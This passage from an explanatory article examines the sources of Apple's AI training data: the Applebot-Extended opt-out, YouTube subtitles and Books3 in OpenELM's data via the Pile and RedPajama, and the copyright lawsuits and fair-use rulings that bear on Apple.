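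A refusal may still help in other ways. FT Strategies, the Financial Times' consulting arm, studied the robots.txt files of 70 large publishers in July 2026 and argues that the file is a dated record of a publisher's position, which could count in negotiations or before a regulator. Known Agents argues in its *Publisher Robots.txt Leaderboard* that the more publishers refuse, the stronger they all are. That seems plausible for large publishers, but a single local newspaper has little leverage whether or not it refuses.

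Publishers that block Applebot-Extended probably lose little traffic, because Apple says it ignores Applebot-Extended when it ranks search results. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers and Wharton that found news publishers lost about 7 percent of their weekly traffic within six weeks of blocking AI crawlers, but that research covers AI crawlers in general.

A publisher that reaches a deal with Apple may not have to reopen its site to training. FT Strategies found that contracts and crawler rules often don't match, because a publisher can deliver its articles through a private feed while its robots.txt file still blocks crawlers. The Associated Press, for example, has an agreement with OpenAI and still blocks GPTBot. A publisher negotiating with Apple over Siri's answers could keep its rule against Applebot-Extended, ask for training to be priced separately, and settle how Apple will count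 and report each use before discussing the rate.

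## Data the opt-out does not reach: YouTube subtitles, public datasets and books

The opt-out covers only pages that Applebot fetches, but Apple has also trained models on datasets that other people compiled. The best-documented example is OpenELM, Apple's family of research models. Apple's paper shows that the training data included a dataset containing the subtitles of 173,536 YouTube videos, and Apple has admitted in court that the data also included a collection of books. It is unclear whether the models in Apple's products were trained on the same material. Authors suing Apple allege that it also bought and scanned printed books. As of early December 2026, no court had ruled on whether Apple's copying was lawful.

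### The YouTube subtitles

In July 2024, Proof News reported, in an investigation co-published with WIRED, that Apple, Nvidia, Anthropic and Salesforce had trained AI models on subtitles from more than 48,000 YouTube channels. The Decoder's *Tech giants allegedly used thousands of YouTube videos for AI training* lists Khan Academy, MIT, Harvard, The Wall Street Journal, NPR and the BBC among the channels. The dataset contained only text.

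Apple could get YouTube subtitles without visiting YouTube, because the nonprofit EleutherAI had already collected them for the Pile, a public training dataset. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes the subtitles as captions written by people, in more than one language. EleutherAI was therefore collecting the words of creators who had written captions or paid someone to write them. The method reportedly broke YouTube's terms of service (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia, Apple, and others allegedly trained AI using 173,000 YouTube videos*). Creators could not have used robots.txt to prevent this, because only YouTube controls the file for its site.

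The link to Apple comes from Apple's own list of OpenELM's sources, which includes the Pile. Figures from Gao and colleagues also support the investigation's count. Dividing their total size for the subtitles by their average document size gives about 173,400 documents, almost exactly the number of videos that Proof News found. In *OpenELM*, Apple says that it used a deduplicated copy of the Pile and skipped very short passages, but it describes no step that would have removed the subtitles.

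The software developer Simon Willison thought the story was nothing new because AI developers had used the Pile widely for years. Specialists knew this, but most of the videos' creators probably did not. Proof News published a search tool so creators could look for their own channels.

### How much of OpenELM's data was subtitles

Apple's paper gives the number of tokens from each source. The table groups them by kind of text.

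| Kind of text | Tokens | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web pages (RefinedWeb and C4) | 840 billion | 47% |
| Computer code | 470 billion | 26% |
| The Pile, a mixture that includes subtitles and books | 207 billion | 12% |
| Scientific papers | 98 billion | 5% |
| Reddit | 89 billion | 5% |
| Books, from RedPajama and Project Gutenberg | 32 billion | 2% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 28 billion | 2% |
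| Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites | 20 billion | 1% |

The first row matters most for website owners. RefinedWeb and C4 are filtered versions of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a nonprofit collects with its crawler, CCBot. An owner who wants to stay out of future versions has to disallow CCBot as well as Applebot-Extended, but this does not remove pages from copies that developers have already downloaded.

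YouTube subtitles made up an estimated 0.05 percent of OpenELM's training data, or roughly one token in 1,900. The Pile supplied 11.6 percent of the training data, and subtitles accounted for 3.73 of the Pile's 825 gibibytes, or 0.45 percent. Gao and colleagues designed the Pile so that a model would see the subtitles twice, which would raise their share of OpenELM's data to about 0.07 percent. Both estimates are based on the assumption that removing duplicates shrank the subtitles and the rest of the Pile equally.

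Apple may still have needed permission despite this small share. Copyright protects each work separately, and a creator whose full transcript is in the dataset has lost just as much even though the dataset also contains billions of lines of code. US courts can also award damages for each infringed work, however small a part of the training data it was.

Permission to use all 173,536 YouTube transcripts might have cost around $700,000. A data broker told Reuters that the market rate was a tenth of a cent per word, and an average transcript would be roughly 4,000 words in English, or about $4. Apple could easily have afforded the total, although finding and signing up the owners of 48,000 channels would have been much harder than paying them.

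### What Apple's denial covers

In response to the 2024 reports, Apple said that OpenELM was a research project and powered none of the company's features. In a March 2026 court filing, it called OpenELM "a non-commercial research model that is not part of Apple Intelligence" (Apple, 2026). This is probably true, since Apple's technical reports describe its product models as separate from OpenELM and trained on different data. There is also no public evidence that OpenELM runs in an Apple product.

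But the denial covers only where Apple uses OpenELM. Apple could have trained its product models on the same public datasets, and its reports do not list the ones it used. In the 2026 filing, Apple admitted that the data for some of its foundation models "contained books or portions thereof", but did not say where the books came from. They could be licensed books (which Apple says it used in 2025), books that are out of copyright, or pirated books.

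When asked about specific datasets, Apple said it lacked enough knowledge to admit or deny the allegations. This is a standard legal response, and US federal courts treat it as a denial. YouTube creators cannot tell from Apple's public statements whether their subtitles were used to train the models on an iPhone.

### Books3 and the authors' lawsuits

Books made up a much larger part of OpenELM's data than subtitles did. Books3, a dataset of about 196,000 books taken from the private file-sharing site Bibliotik, could have reached OpenELM through two datasets, the Pile and RedPajama. Books3 accounts for about 12 percent of the Pile, which would be some 25 billion tokens of Apple's data. The part of RedPajama called "Books" supplied another 26 billion. Together, these could make up as much as 3 percent of the total, roughly fifty times the subtitles' share.

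The first copyright suit against Apple over AI concerned these books. The horror writer Grady Hendrix and the fantasy writer Jennifer Roberson filed it on September 5, 2025, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2025), a site that tracks AI lawsuits. They pointed out that Apple had disclosed using RedPajama, and that Hugging Face, which hosts RedPajama, had stated until April 2024 that the dataset included Books3, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Hit With Copyright Class Action Over Pirated Books Dataset* (2025). They also alleged that Applebot might have copied books from shadow libraries, online collections of works copied without permission.

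Two similar suits followed in October. Susana Martinez-Conde and Stephen Macknik, neuroscientists at the State University of New York, filed one, alleging that Apple had also trained on e-books sold through its own books app (Bloomberg Law's *Apple Accused of AI Copyright Infringement by SUNY Professors*, 2025). The novelist Tasha Alexander filed the other. The court combined all three cases as Hendrix v. Apple. The plaintiffs' lawyers do not mention the e-book claim in their current summary of the case (Keller Rohrback's *Apple Intelligence*), though it could be in the latest complaint, which they filed under seal.

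In its March 30, 2026 answer to the combined complaint, Apple admitted that it had trained OpenELM on RedPajama's "Books" and that RedPajama included Books3. Together, these admissions leave little doubt that OpenELM was trained on pirated books, though Apple did not draw that conclusion. Apple said it did not know whether the plaintiffs' books were among them.

The public evidence for the claim about shadow libraries looks much weaker. In their heading for that claim, the plaintiffs say only that Apple's models "likely used multiple shadow libraries", and Apple denies it. Their lawyers have since had months to request Apple's internal documents, so the sealed complaint may contain better evidence.

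In the same filing, Apple confirmed two licensing reports that had relied on unnamed sources. It has an agreement with Shutterstock that covers machine learning, and it has communicated with Condé Nast, NBC News and IAC about their article archives. It gave no prices.

Apple's other defenses include claims that copyright owners licensed the use, perhaps only by implication, or waited too long to object. Apple could try similar arguments against a website owner who knew about the training opt-out and never used it. An opt-out rule would make such arguments harder.

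### The other suits

| Case | Claim | Apple's answer | Latest status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hendrix v. Apple, September 2025 | Apple trained on pirated books and, in the newest complaint, bought and scanned others | Partial admissions about OpenELM; otherwise denies the claims and argues fair use | Evidence gathering until April 30, 2027; no trial date |
| Martinez-Conde v. Apple (the neuroscientists), October 2025 | Pirated books, plus e-books from Apple's own app | Answered as part of Hendrix | Combined with Hendrix |
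| Ted Entertainment v. Apple (the YouTube creators), 2026 | Violation of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act | None found | No ruling found |
| Cambronne v. Anthropic (the Carreyrou group), amended March 2026 | Apple's product models relied on the Pile and Books3 | None found | No ruling found |
| Shareholder suit, 2026 | Apple's leaders knowingly used copyrighted material | None found | No ruling found |

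The YouTube creators' case could depend on a different law from the authors' cases. In the *Consolidated Class Action Complaint*, Ted Entertainment, Matt Fisher and Golfholics sue on behalf of themselves and other creators under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. This claim is separate from ordinary copyright infringement, so a finding that training is fair use would not necessarily end the case. The claim would fit the OpenELM subtitles poorly if the only evidence were that Apple used the Pile, because EleutherAI collected those subtitles.

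The *Amended Complaint* (2026) in Cambronne names Apple and seven other AI developers, including Google, OpenAI and Meta. Cambronne Inc. appears to be the company of John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed the blood-testing firm Theranos. The claim is about Apple's product models, so OpenELM's research purpose would be no defense. Apple has admitted that the data for some of these models contained books, but not that it used the Pile or Books3 to train them.

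The shareholder suit is a derivative action, in which a shareholder sues a company's leaders on the company's behalf. Any damages normally go to the company, so the suit would not pay creators directly. The shareholder alleges that Apple's executives and directors knew their use of copyrighted material could lead to lawsuits, according to Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*.

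### Project Borders

On November 2, 2026, the Hendrix plaintiffs filed a new complaint, also alleging that Apple bought and scanned printed books to train AI. They allege that the program began in 2025 under the name Project Borders, according to The Publisher's *Apple ran its own book scanning project, court papers say* (2026).

Entangled Text's *Apple scanned print books for its AI* (2026) gives more detail, though it is a weaker source, published by a company that sells AI writing tools. By its account, the authors allege that Apple found scanning cheaper than licensing e-books and kept the scans in central repositories. They reportedly quote an Apple engineer as saying the company was building a repository of all the printed information in the world.

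These are all allegations, and Apple's March answer neither admits nor denies them because it came seven months earlier. The court has agreed to keep some details of the project secret, and Apple asked it to seal the number of scans, according to Entangled Text. If so, Apple very likely did scan books, since otherwise it would have no number to seal. But this doesn't show whether Apple has trained any models on the scans, or which ones.

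An author has no technical way to refuse this kind of copying, because Apple can buy a novel in a bookshop even if the publisher keeps it off the web.

### Whether the copying was fair use

Buying a book does not ordinarily include the right to copy it, so Apple relies on fair use for books it has not licensed. US courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied and the effect on the market for the original. Apple's description of OpenELM as non-commercial research is meant to help with the first factor. A research purpose usually helps a defendant but does not automatically make copying lawful.

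The most relevant ruling so far came in June 2025, in a case that authors brought against Anthropic. The company had first downloaded large collections from shadow libraries. It later spent tens of millions of dollars on used books and cut off their spines to scan them, according to Tech Brew (2026). Judge William Alsup considered these acts separately:

- Training on the books was fair use, because Anthropic used them to make something very different from the originals.
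- Scanning the purchased books was also fair use. Anthropic had paid for each copy, and it destroyed the paper version and kept a digital one in its place.
- Keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic had taken books it could have bought, and a plan to train on some of them later did not excuse that.

Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 465,000 books.

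By Alsup's reasoning, Project Borders would be easier for Apple to defend than Books3, even if it involved far more books. The plaintiffs have framed their case to fit that reasoning, accusing Apple of keeping books in "private, permanent data libraries", which closely resembles the conduct Alsup found unlawful. Apple can reply that it got Books3 as part of a public research dataset, while Anthropic took books directly from pirate sites. It is unclear how much this would help, since the books were pirated either way.

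Apple's filing cites this ruling and one in favor of Meta, also from June 2025, as proof that training is fair use, but leaves out the parts that favor authors. In the Meta case, Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that training could often be unlawful if the resulting models flooded the market with competing works. He ruled for Meta largely because the authors had not offered good evidence of this. The authors suing Apple now make the same argument about competition. Neither ruling binds Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in Apple's case.

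She has asked both sides to consider an early decision on fair use, and they proposed schedules that would settle that question before the court decides whether the case can proceed as a class action, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World. Keller Rohrback reports that a hearing on motions that could decide the case without a trial is currently set for December 3, 2027. Authors may wait at least another year for an answer.

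The proposed class covers only works with a registered copyright. Most blog posts and YouTube captions are unregistered, so their owners would probably receive nothing from a settlement like Anthropic's. Apple also invokes the three-year time limit on copyright claims. The pending suit generally pauses that limit for members of the proposed class, but not for others. If the three years began when Apple released OpenELM in April 2024, an owner outside the class would have to sue over it by April 2027, eight months before the hearing.
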